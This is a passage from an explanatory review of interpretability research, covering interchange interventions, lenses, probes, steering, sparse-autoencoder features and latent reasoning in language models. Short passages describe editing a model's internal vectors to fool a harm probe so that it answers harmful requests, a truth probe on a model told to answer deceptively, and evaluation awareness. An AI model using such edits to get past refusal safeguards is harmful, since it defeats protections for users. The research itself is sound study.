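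Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the position signal. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until transplants along it produce the desired answer. They then made transplants between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. They measured success as the percentage by which the transplant reduced the correct name's lead in logits. At 100 per cent the lead is gone, above 100 the wrong name leads, and below zero the correct name's lead has grown.

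| Transplanted part | Reduction in the lead | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

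The comparison between the first two rows matters because the whole MLP includes the learned direction. Transplanting all of it gives the MLP exactly the values it would have if the names were in the other order. If the position signal normally passed through this MLP, the lead should have shrunk, but it grew slightly. Transplanting the learned direction had its effect only when the rest of the MLP kept its old values, a combination that neither sentence produces.

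In the residual stream, patching along the whole direction had a large effect, and removing the disconnected part of the direction changed that effect little. "Disconnected" has a looser meaning here, because later layers as a group can use every direction in the stream. Makelov and colleagues removed only the part that the three name mover heads can't use to direct their attention.

They tested the directions on new names, places and sentence patterns, so the MLP result was not due to memorised examples. They also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the lead even more than the direction in the real MLP did. A random MLP can't have learned anything about names, so the existence of such a direction depends more on where an MLP is located than on what it does.

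### Editing facts in layers that may not store them

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Transplants along a learned direction could make the model give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, although transplanting the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

ROME, a method for overwriting single facts, changes an MLP's output matrix instead of its internal values. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resemble an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all its effect. Such an edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the model keeps the original fact, though that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the answer.

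Xun's ROME-style parameter edits succeeded at the trained point, but this does not show that the unedited library rows influenced the answer.

### Is the effect an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the version of the original paper that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024.

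Wu and colleagues' main argument is that a correct explanation can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. They use a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and calculates the answer as 2h₂ + h₃. The answer is always x, and h₃ carries it. When x is 1, transplanting h₃ from a run with x = 5 correctly gives 5. But the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the answer unchanged. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that a transplant along this vector gives only 1.8.

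This failure depends on the vector's length. The transplant formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling, the transplant gives 5 again, so h₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to widen the gap, but here it closes the gap. The supposedly misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the coordinates makes the two directions swap roles. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because there the whole MLP has almost no effect.

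Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a disconnected part is normal in real representations and doesn't indicate a problem. A network's internal values vary with its input in many directions, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the directions that later weights ignore.

They are also unconvinced by the 46.7 per cent, because the transplant made the model predict the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. A percentage can exaggerate a tiny change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead in logits halves but the prediction stays the same. The objection has limited force here because the right name's average lead corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. Halving such a lead is a substantial change, and Makelov and colleagues note that three components with this much influence would reverse the answer. The criticism of the factual experiment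 is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction may do no more than return the other prompt's answer.

The two groups also differ on what counts as a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues require that the unedited model use it on ordinary inputs, although they admit they have no general definition of a true explanation. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts the results of interventions. In their view, a response that appears only under intervention is still a fact about the network, and a well-supported example of such a response would be evidence of "latent causal structure".

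The table for h₁ and h₂ is compatible with both views. The component may do nothing, or it may contain two mechanisms that always cancel, one raising the score by 2 and the other lowering it by 2. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely in GPT-2, because nearly every MLP along the signal's path would need such a pair, and a pair can be found even when the weights are random. Their view is more useful for finding out whether the answer normally passes through the MLP. But for someone who wants to know what an edit could make the model do, the effect of the edit matters even if the unedited model never produces it.

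### How the training objective inflates an effect

In the GPT-2 experiment, even the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7 against 123.6 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can exceed the whole. Let Δ be the difference between a component's values on the two inputs, and let w describe how strongly the score responds to each value. For small changes, a transplant along a direction d of length 1 then has the effect

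effect of d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

and transplanting everything has the effect w · Δ. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, as the +2 and −2 in the earlier example add up to 0. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest moves the score back.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. The whole has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest effect of any single direction, relative to the whole, is

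½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle in the last internal state before the readout, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, and for that angle the formula gives a maximum effect of about 3.3 times that of the whole.

How close a learned direction comes to this maximum depends on its training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the new answer becomes more probable, even after the transplant has matched the effect of changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared error that is smallest when the two effects are equal, using 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

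Transplanting the entire last state before the readout must have the same effect as changing the input, because everything that influences the answer passes through that state. Directions trained with cross-entropy in this state had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as this total effect, depending on the model. When the same starting directions were trained with squared error instead, the median distance from the total effect was only 3 per cent. Since only the objective differed, most of the excess must come from the objective.

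Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested 18,221 locations (each one layer at one part of the sentence) inside six smaller models. At 16,489 of them, intervening on the direction trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than intervening on the whole state. At 4,300 locations, the direction changed the answer even though the whole state had no detectable positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the total effect.

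One of the larger discrepancies came from a film review that included the words "I cherished it". Transplanting the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9 per cent of the total effect, while transplanting only the learned direction produced 86 per cent. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their original values, the learned direction's effect also fell to 9 per cent, so it had worked mainly by making later heads attend more to the verb. Across all locations, holding attention fixed removed 58 per cent of the learned direction's excess over the whole-state effect but kept 90 per cent of the whole-state effect.

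Changing the objective to a squared error doesn't prevent an excessive effect if the target is wrong. A location inside a model usually carries only part of the total effect, so a direction trained to reproduce all of it still did too much. Directions trained to match the whole-state effect at their own location came close to it. Untrained directions can also exceed the whole-state effect. The average difference between the inputs, used as a direction, had about 0.88 times that effect, but a direction halfway between this difference and the average gradient had 2.11 times that effect.

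This affects how researchers compare methods. CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, gives higher scores to larger effects. DAS's published scores on it are typically two to three times those of whole-state transplants. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models and found that essentially all of DAS's lead came from effects exceeding those the whole state produced at the same locations. The lead is therefore not evidence that DAS locates concepts better.

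They recommend that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction also measure the whole-state effect, alone and together with one other part of the sentence. If the learned direction has a larger effect, researchers shouldn't count the excess as further evidence about the location. If only the learned direction has an effect, they shouldn't conclude that the model uses the location. Repeating the test with attention held fixed shows whether the effect depends on changes in attention. The check needs at most five runs of the model per pair of inputs, but it can miss effects that require three or more parts of the sentence at once.

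A result above 100 per cent doesn't mean that the direction itself is wrong. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream reached 140.7 per cent, but they had independent evidence for it. Without using DAS, they calculated which direction most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the one DAS learned, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

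## Does a clear reading of a component predict its influence on the answer?

Makelov and colleagues had independent evidence that later heads used the direction they studied in the residual stream, but often the only evidence for a component's role is that a probe or lens can read it clearly. If editing such a component leaves the answer unchanged, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may not use the information for this answer. It may use a copy that the edit did not change, stored in another form, such as a different direction or token position. Or the edit may be badly designed, for example because it is too weak or leaves the model in a state that later layers can't process. In the railway example, the driver may not need the time, may take it from the paper sheet, or may be unable to read the new entry because someone wrote it in the wrong column.

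### The Jacobian lens and the workspace

The logit lens assumes that all layers represent tokens in the same way, which works near the end of a model but often fails in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which first translates the intermediate state into the form that the last layer uses.

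A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state when one number of the intermediate state rises slightly. The lens averages these slopes over many prompts and over the present and later token positions, as Yan, Ding and colleagues explain in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026):

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

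Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, norm is the model's rescaling step, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ leaves its input unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

Because the lens averages over many contexts, its reading describes what a state tends to make the model output. Suppose raising an internal value by 1 raises the score for "Paris" by 2 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the other half. The lens uses the average slope, 1, in every context. If the value is 3, the lens adds 3 to its score for "Paris", even in a context where the value has no influence.

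Slopes are also exact only for very small changes. Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B that the resulting error grows with distance from the last layer, so an unclear reading in an early layer may be a failure of the lens. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total sensitivity, so the average may describe few individual positions well.

Gurnee and colleagues used this lens to identify content that a model can report and use flexibly in different tasks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that they call this content a workspace and place it between 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth. A concept appears more strongly in the workspace when the task requires the model to reason with it than when the model can process it automatically. They supported this account with interventions on closed models, but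 many users of the lens only look at its readings and do not intervene.

### Similar lens readings, different effects on the answer

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) tested how well lens readings predict influence in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model. Each prompt contained a table that assigned letters to four languages, followed by a short passage and an instruction. In one example, the table assigned W to Finnish, K to Japanese, V to Swedish and Z to Turkish, and the passage was in Japanese.

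| Task | Instruction | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Name the language of the passage | Japanese | 98% |
| Flexible | Give the letter for that language | K | 94% |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its letter | V | 100% |
| Control | Say whether the passage contains a question mark | No | 94% |

The language was easier to read with the lens in the flexible task than in the control task, although the model was equally accurate on both. A single linear probe trained on all the tasks together could still identify the language in the control task, where the question didn't require it. The probe identified the correct language out of 20 in 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 80.8 per cent in the report task and 9 per cent when Mazaheri shuffled the training labels.

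Mazaheri put the same table in every prompt because, if only the flexible prompts had contained the word "Japanese", the lens might have picked up the printed word. In a version without the shared table, the difference between the flexible and control tasks was 26 per cent larger.

For the main comparison, Mazaheri transplanted internal values from a prompt with a passage in another language, such as Swedish. If the model looks up the transplanted language in the table from its own prompt, it should answer V. The Swedish prompt had a separate random table, so copying that prompt's answer would usually give a different letter.

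Mazaheri transplanted three parts of the model at layer 39, using the same 80 prompt pairs for each. The answer margin in the table is the model's preference for the predicted letter over the remaining wrong letters.

| Transplanted part | Change in lens score | Change in answer margin | Predicted letter newly chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | +1.83 | +2.56 | 29 of 80 |
| Output of all attention heads | +1.68 | +0.44 | 1 of 80 |
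| Output of one head | +1.63 | +0.35 | 0 of 80 |

The lens score is logarithmic, so these increases mean the new language rose in the lens's ranking by a factor of about 68, 48 and 43. Transplanting the residual stream moved the answer margin about seven times as far as transplanting the single head, although an analyst who saw only the lens readings would have expected three similar effects. Within each row, pairs with a larger lens shift tended to have a larger answer shift, but the correlations were only 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08.

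The residual stream after layer 39 includes that layer's attention output and everything that earlier layers added. The attention output evidently accounts for most of the lens shift, but the answer depends on more than that. In another test, Mazaheri transplanted all 14 attention and MLP outputs in layers 36 to 42. This raised the rate of the predicted answer by only 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while transplanting the stream after layer 42 raised it by 42.5 points. Transplanting the stream at layer 33 alone had no effect. Perhaps the earlier stream and the later outputs must change together, just as a driver who leaves at the earlier of two times will leave later only if both times become later. Or the 14 transplanted outputs may not have fit with the rest of the model's state.

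Mazaheri also checked whether the direction the lens reads affects the answer. Removing the new language's lens direction from the transplanted stream at layer 39 lowered the rate of the predicted answer by 11 to 19 percentage points. Removing a random direction, scaled to remove the same amount, changed the rate by about one point at most. Removing the directions of other languages had almost no effect on average, and the largest drop was about four points. The lens therefore reads something the model uses, but at least half of the stream's effect remained after that direction was removed.

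The model needs the language to give the right letter, so these results rule out the explanation that it doesn't use the language. They support the explanation that it uses the language partly in another form. The edit to the attention outputs could still have been badly built, since those transplants left most of the old state in place. The comparison also comes from one layer of one model and one way of pairing the prompts, and it concerns a concept's rank in the lens, which correlated only weakly (0.24) with Gurnee and colleagues' measure of workspace membership.

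### How a saturating scale hides differences

Mazaheri's main measure of visibility was the percentile rank, which is 1 if the lens ranks the right word above every other token in the vocabulary:

R = 1 − (number of tokens ranked higher) / (vocabulary size − 1)

The model's vocabulary has 248,320 tokens, so R is very close to 1 for any word ranked near the top. The table above therefore uses the lens score L = −log₁₀(rank), which rises by 1 each time the rank improves tenfold.

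| Improvement in rank | Change in R | Change in L |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 25,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 to 100 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| 25 to 1 | 0.0001 | 1.40 |

R barely changes when a word moves from rank 25 to the top of the lens's ranking. A high percentile rank can also make a representation look stronger than it is. In one control prompt, the passage's language had a percentile rank of 0.9953 at layer 45 but was only 1,155th in the ranking, and the top words were related to sentences.

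The choice of scale affected Mazaheri's conclusions about where the model gathers the language. On the logarithmic scale, transplanting the stream at layer 39 had 25 to 38 times the effect of any transplant in much earlier layers. On the percentile scale, the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.7, too small to show a difference between the layers. The percentile scale also made the effect of the attention output look nearly equal to that of the whole stream at layer 39 (0.0135 against 0.0137), whereas on the logarithmic scale it was 85 per cent of the stream's effect. However, a better scale can't remove the mismatch between reading and influence, because the comparison of the three transplants already used the logarithmic one.

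### Heads that matter but do not carry an operation

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) applied four tests to attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using tasks that involved arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Quirke set heads to zero to find which ones a task needs, trained probes on their outputs, and restored their original values after an ablation. Finally, Quirke transplanted a head's output into a prompt that asked for a different operation. If the head carries the operation itself, transplanting its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

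For clock times in Qwen, zeroing the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cut its probability by a factor of about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's values at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage, compared with 6 per cent at the answer positions. The heads that Quirke selected in the three models also contained readable information, and probes on groups of five heads identified the type of task with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy.

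Transplanting the leading head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. A transplant from another subtraction prompt raised it even more, by 1.338, so the effect was not specific to addition. This head is in the first layer, where it works directly on token embeddings, so it may mostly carry information about the prompt's wording.

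The other heads that Quirke could repair at the prompt positions also failed to transfer an operation:

| Model and task | Component | Share of damage repaired | Effect of the transplant on the other operation's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | One head | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | One head | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | Another head | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | One head | 1.02 | +0.001 |
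| Mistral, dates | Five heads | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparisons | One head | 0.95 | Controls moved as much |
| Mistral, comparisons | Five heads | 0.83 | Controls moved as much |

The repair test is weaker evidence of a head's role than it may seem. Restoring a head's original values at every position always undoes the ablation completely, whatever the head contains. Restoring them at only some positions therefore shows where the head is needed but not what it contributes there.

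Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, adding a known task direction to Qwen's residual stream raised success on a comparison task from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In the second, Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times to add or subtract single digits. In one model, an added direction overrode the instruction in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the best random direction. The other two models didn't develop a suitable internal state to test.

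None of these controls shows that an attention head's output can override an explicit instruction in a full-sized model. Removing the heads damages performance on the task, so the model does use them. The results can't show whether the operation is stored in another form, perhaps across many components, or whether the transplants were unsuitable for moving it.

The same uncertainty affects another test, on problems such as (7 + 2) × 3. Quirke found a direction in Qwen that distinguished addition from subtraction inside the brackets, and added it to try to switch the model from one operation to the other. This never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts either way, so a true success rate above about 11 per cent is unlikely. Replacing the multiplication with another addition gave the same result. But in the multiplication problems, one of the two switches barely affected the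 output, so its failure is weaker evidence.

### When a probe performs better than the model

In the experiments above, the model could do the task, but *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) studied a task that models do badly even though a probe on their internal states does it well. Eight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, read text descriptions of engineering sketches and had to choose the relation between two elements, such as "parallel" or "tangent", from eight options. They were scored by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms on each option and averages the results across options. Random guessing would score about 0.125.

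Linear probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8 per cent of the time. Correcting for such label biases raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, so the biases explain only part of the gap.

But the comparison favours the probes, because Liang and colleagues trained them on thousands of labelled examples and gave the models none. Probes on copies of the models with random weights scored 0.475 to 0.546, and a more flexible classifier that received only the numbers in the sketch scored about 0.70. Much of what the probes read is therefore information from the input that has passed through the network, and the probes may do some of the geometry themselves. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may also detect something merely correlated with its target, such as word frequency when the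 target is part of speech.

Liang and colleagues also ran two kinds of intervention on three of the models. In one, they added noise to a sketch element's embeddings and then restored the original values at a later layer. Restoring them at layer 4 recovered 75 to 84 per cent of the probe's original predictions. This test traces how information reaches the probe, but it doesn't measure the model's answer.

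In the other intervention, steering, Liang and colleagues did measure the effect on the answer. They took the average difference between the internal states for "parallel" pairs and unrelated pairs, scaled it to length 1, and added it at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Even at the highest strength, at most 7.0 per cent of 200 answers changed to "parallel". Ten random directions changed between 0.5 and 8.2 per cent, so the chosen direction did no better than random ones.

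Training changed the answers much more. Liang and colleagues trained the three models on 400 labelled examples using LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model. The models' scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. The training may have taught the models to use relations they already represented or created new representations of them.

This study rules out none of the three explanations. The models may answer poorly because they don't use the information, or because they use it in a form that has little effect on the choice of label. Liang and colleagues don't report a direction that succeeded at the same layers and strengths, so the steering edit may also have been badly built.

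### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, include such a positive control. They asked Gemma 2-2B for answers in JSON, a data format, and the model always wrapped them in code fences, the marks that set off code in a text. They built a direction by subtracting the unembedding row for the fence from the row for an opening curly bracket. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 at a strength of 3.5 removed the fences for every test question without affecting the answers. The added vector was only 0.6 per cent as long as the internal state. None of 100 random directions of equal length removed the fences, nor did any of ten directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens.

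Galeone and colleagues then tested questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly. But adding the average difference between the two groups' activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Amplifying a feature that responds to unknown names up to 50-fold didn't increase refusals either.

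They also built a detection direction from tokens that typically begin a cautious answer, such as "Unfortunately". Applied at a strength of 15, this direction reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. To compare detection with control, they built another direction from tokens that begin a refusal and measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine was 0.12 in Gemma 2-2B and no higher than 0.20 in three other models.

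Galeone and colleagues interpret this small positive value as a consistent sign of the gap between detecting and steering. However, their token lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", while one promotes "It" and the other suppresses it. If all the tokens had perpendicular unembedding rows of equal length, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The similar values across models may therefore come largely from the choice of tokens.

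A cosine near zero also doesn't show that the model ignores the information. Suppose an invented name raises three internal values by 10 each, while other differences between names change them by only about 1. A probe on any one of the three would detect invented names perfectly. If the readout uses only the third value, a probe on the first has a direction perpendicular to the one the readout uses. Editing the first value then doesn't change the answer, even though the model uses the same information through the third.

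Galeone and colleagues found evidence of this kind of duplication. Their two detection directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11. They conclude that the cosine can't predict whether a behaviour is steerable. Even the direction that removed code fences was almost perpendicular to a direction calculated from the model's internal states.

They also tried rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards refusal. On 60 new questions about invented things, refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obvious inventions and from 13 to 60 per cent for subtle ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. The benefit of the rotation is uncertain, because they didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions, and in a preliminary test it had produced 17 refusals out of 20, compared with 18 for the rotated one.

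The experiment with code fences rules out a general failure of the steering method in this model. Without any intervention, Gemma refused 40 per cent of the obvious inventions and none of the real questions. Llama-3.2-1B refused all the invented names while answering questions about real ones. Both models must therefore use some form of the distinction between real and invented things, even if the detection directions that Galeone and colleagues tested don't capture it well.

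Perfect detection also gives little guidance on where to intervene. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100 per cent accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, but an intervention had its largest and by far its clearest effect at layer 5.

### Features found by correlation and used by intervention

Researchers often look for steering directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable topics. To find the features behind a behaviour, researchers usually check which ones are active when it occurs. This only establishes a correlation, but they then amplify or remove those features to change the behaviour.

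In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that were high on both rankings reversed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 reversed 27 per cent. Removing features that were high only on alignment with the probe reversed 6 per cent, and removing random features reversed 1 per cent.

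Editing the features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading about five times as much as editing the shared ones, so their weak effect on the answer wasn't due to a failure to change the internal state. Other features must contribute more to the answer. The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12.2 against 8.5 per cent).

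Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain mathematically why such gaps arise. They compare the change that a linear probe predicts for an edit with the intervention attribution, which is the edit's effect as estimated from the model's gradients:

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

H is the internal state, Δ(H) is the change the edit makes to it, and ∇F(H) describes how strongly the output responds to a small change in each internal value. If ρ is the probe's prediction, the gap splits exactly into three terms:

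ρ − α = s + c − e

The term s is the difference between the slope across prompts and the model's local response. Suppose an internal value is always 0 or 1, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 at some point between those values but is flat near 0 and near 1. The slope across prompts is then 1, but a small edit to the internal value has no effect on the output.

The term c arises when another internal value changes along with the one the probe reads. If h₁ and h₂ are always equal and the output is h₂, a probe on h₁ predicts that raising h₁ alone by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the real effect is zero because the output depends only on h₂.

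The term e matters for ablations, where the size of the edit varies between prompts. Suppose a feature is 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others, and the output responds to it only on that one prompt, with a slope of 1. Removing the feature lowers the output by 1 on average. Multiplying the average edit (−1) by the average slope (0.1) gives a change of only −0.1, which is too small because the edit and the slope vary together.

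Guo and colleagues also prove that observing the model on ordinary prompts can't always determine what an edit will do. If h₂ is 0 on every prompt, the formulas h₁ and h₁ + 5h₂ give the same output on these prompts, but raising h₂ by 1 has no effect under the first and adds 5 under the second. Any score based only on observed values and outputs must be identical for both. Dormant directions are hard to anticipate for the same reason.

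They measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For features chosen by a statistical importance score, the median attribution in each model was only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the size of the probe's slope. When they made small steering edits, the median ratio of the real effect to the attribution was 1.00, which confirmed that the gradients were right.

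When Guo and colleagues removed single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. Random guesses between up and down would be right about 50 per cent of the time. One reason the probe scored lower is that it reads only the last token position, where many of the features were never active, and the comparison counts a prediction of no change as wrong.

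Which features looked most useful also depended on the score. Attribution identified the feature with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, the importance score in three and the size of the probe's slope in one. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest importance score barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

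Because the gradients matched the real effects of small edits, a badly built edit can't explain the gap there. The term c measures how much of the gap comes from information elsewhere in the state, though it doesn't identify every form in which the model uses a concept. Gradients are reliable only for limited changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. A zero gradient also doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. In Gong and colleagues' example, a backup can have the same gradient as a component with no role.

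## Do latent reasoning steps carry the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. A person can read the written steps, change one and see whether the answer changes. Latent reasoning replaces the written steps with vectors, which someone might try to decode and edit in the same way. Some models store intermediate results in these vectors, but in several others, replacing the vectors hardly affects the answer.

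### How Coconut replaces words with vectors

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, a model uses its final state h to choose a token and then takes that token's embedding as its next input. Coconut skips the choice:

written step: next input = embedding of the token chosen from h

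latent step: next input = h

Each vector fed back in this way is a latent thought. After a fixed number of thoughts, four to six in most of the experiments below, the model returns to ordinary text. Choosing a word discards whatever else h contained. A latent thought skips that choice, so it could in principle represent several possible next steps at once.

Training starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with latent thoughts in stages. Hao and colleagues point out that the training objective rewards the model only for predicting the text that follows a thought, not for compressing the step the thought replaces. The question remains in the input, so attention heads at the answer position can read it directly. The objective doesn't distinguish answers that come through the thoughts from answers that bypass them.

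### Giving a model the thoughts from another question

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared written and latent reasoning in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They first trained the models on logic puzzles, using five thoughts for latent reasoning.

In one experiment, researchers trained a probe to recognise harmful requests, then made the smallest change to the model's internal vectors that lowered the probe's estimate of harm. An edit succeeded if the model then answered a harmful request. In two Llama models, editing the written reasoning succeeded in 50 and 58 per cent of cases, while editing the latent thoughts succeeded in 5 and 0 per cent. The contrast was not clear in the other two models. In Qwen 2.5 the corresponding rates were 12 and 10 per cent, and in Falcon 3 even editing all generated tokens succeeded in only 9 per cent.

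A similar experiment on the personality of the answers included a better positive control. Changing all tokens produced the intended personality every time in all four models. Changing only the written reasoning raised its frequency to between 47 and 100 per cent, but changing only the thoughts moved it by less than five percentage points. Still, a model that learned to produce thoughts for logic puzzles may not have learned to encode harmfulness or personality in them. Written reasoning also usually has far more than five tokens, so editing it probably changed more of the model's state.

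Swapping thoughts between questions doesn't require guessing which property they carry. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the reasoning it had produced for a different question from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after | Answers changed | Accuracy with thoughts, before and after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
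| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

Swapping the thoughts changed between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers, so they had some influence. But accuracy stayed almost the same, which suggests that they didn't carry information needed for the question. If they had, the swap should mostly have turned right answers into wrong ones.

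The comparison with written reasoning is of limited value because written reasoning may state an answer outright, and a model that copied the letter from another question's reasoning would score about 25 per cent. The models had also learned to use thoughts on logic puzzles, not exam questions. The swap therefore shows that the thoughts contributed little on MMLU, but they might contribute more on a task for which the model had learned to use them.

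### Shortcut learning and bypasses

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on data that contained a misleading pattern, or shortcut. In one version of MMLU, about 75 per cent of the correct answers in the training set were option C. After this training, about 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers on a balanced test were C, compared with about 30 per cent after training on the original data.

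HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining several facts. In training, each question came after a long passage that was closely related to the correct answer but never stated it. The model was then tested with and without such passages.

| Test questions | Accuracy after training without passages | Accuracy after training with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passage favours the right answer | Slightly above 60% | Nearly 100% |
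| No passage | Slightly above 60% | 13% |
| Passage favours a wrong answer | Slightly above 60% | Nearly 0% |

The model had clearly learned to take its answer from the passage. This is strong evidence of shortcut learning, which concerns which part of the input determines the answer. It doesn't show whether that information reached the answer through the model's thoughts or bypassed them. The thoughts might carry the topic of the passage to the answer, in which case the model would depend on both the shortcut and the thoughts. A model that takes no shortcut could also bypass its thoughts, by working out every step correctly while processing the question.

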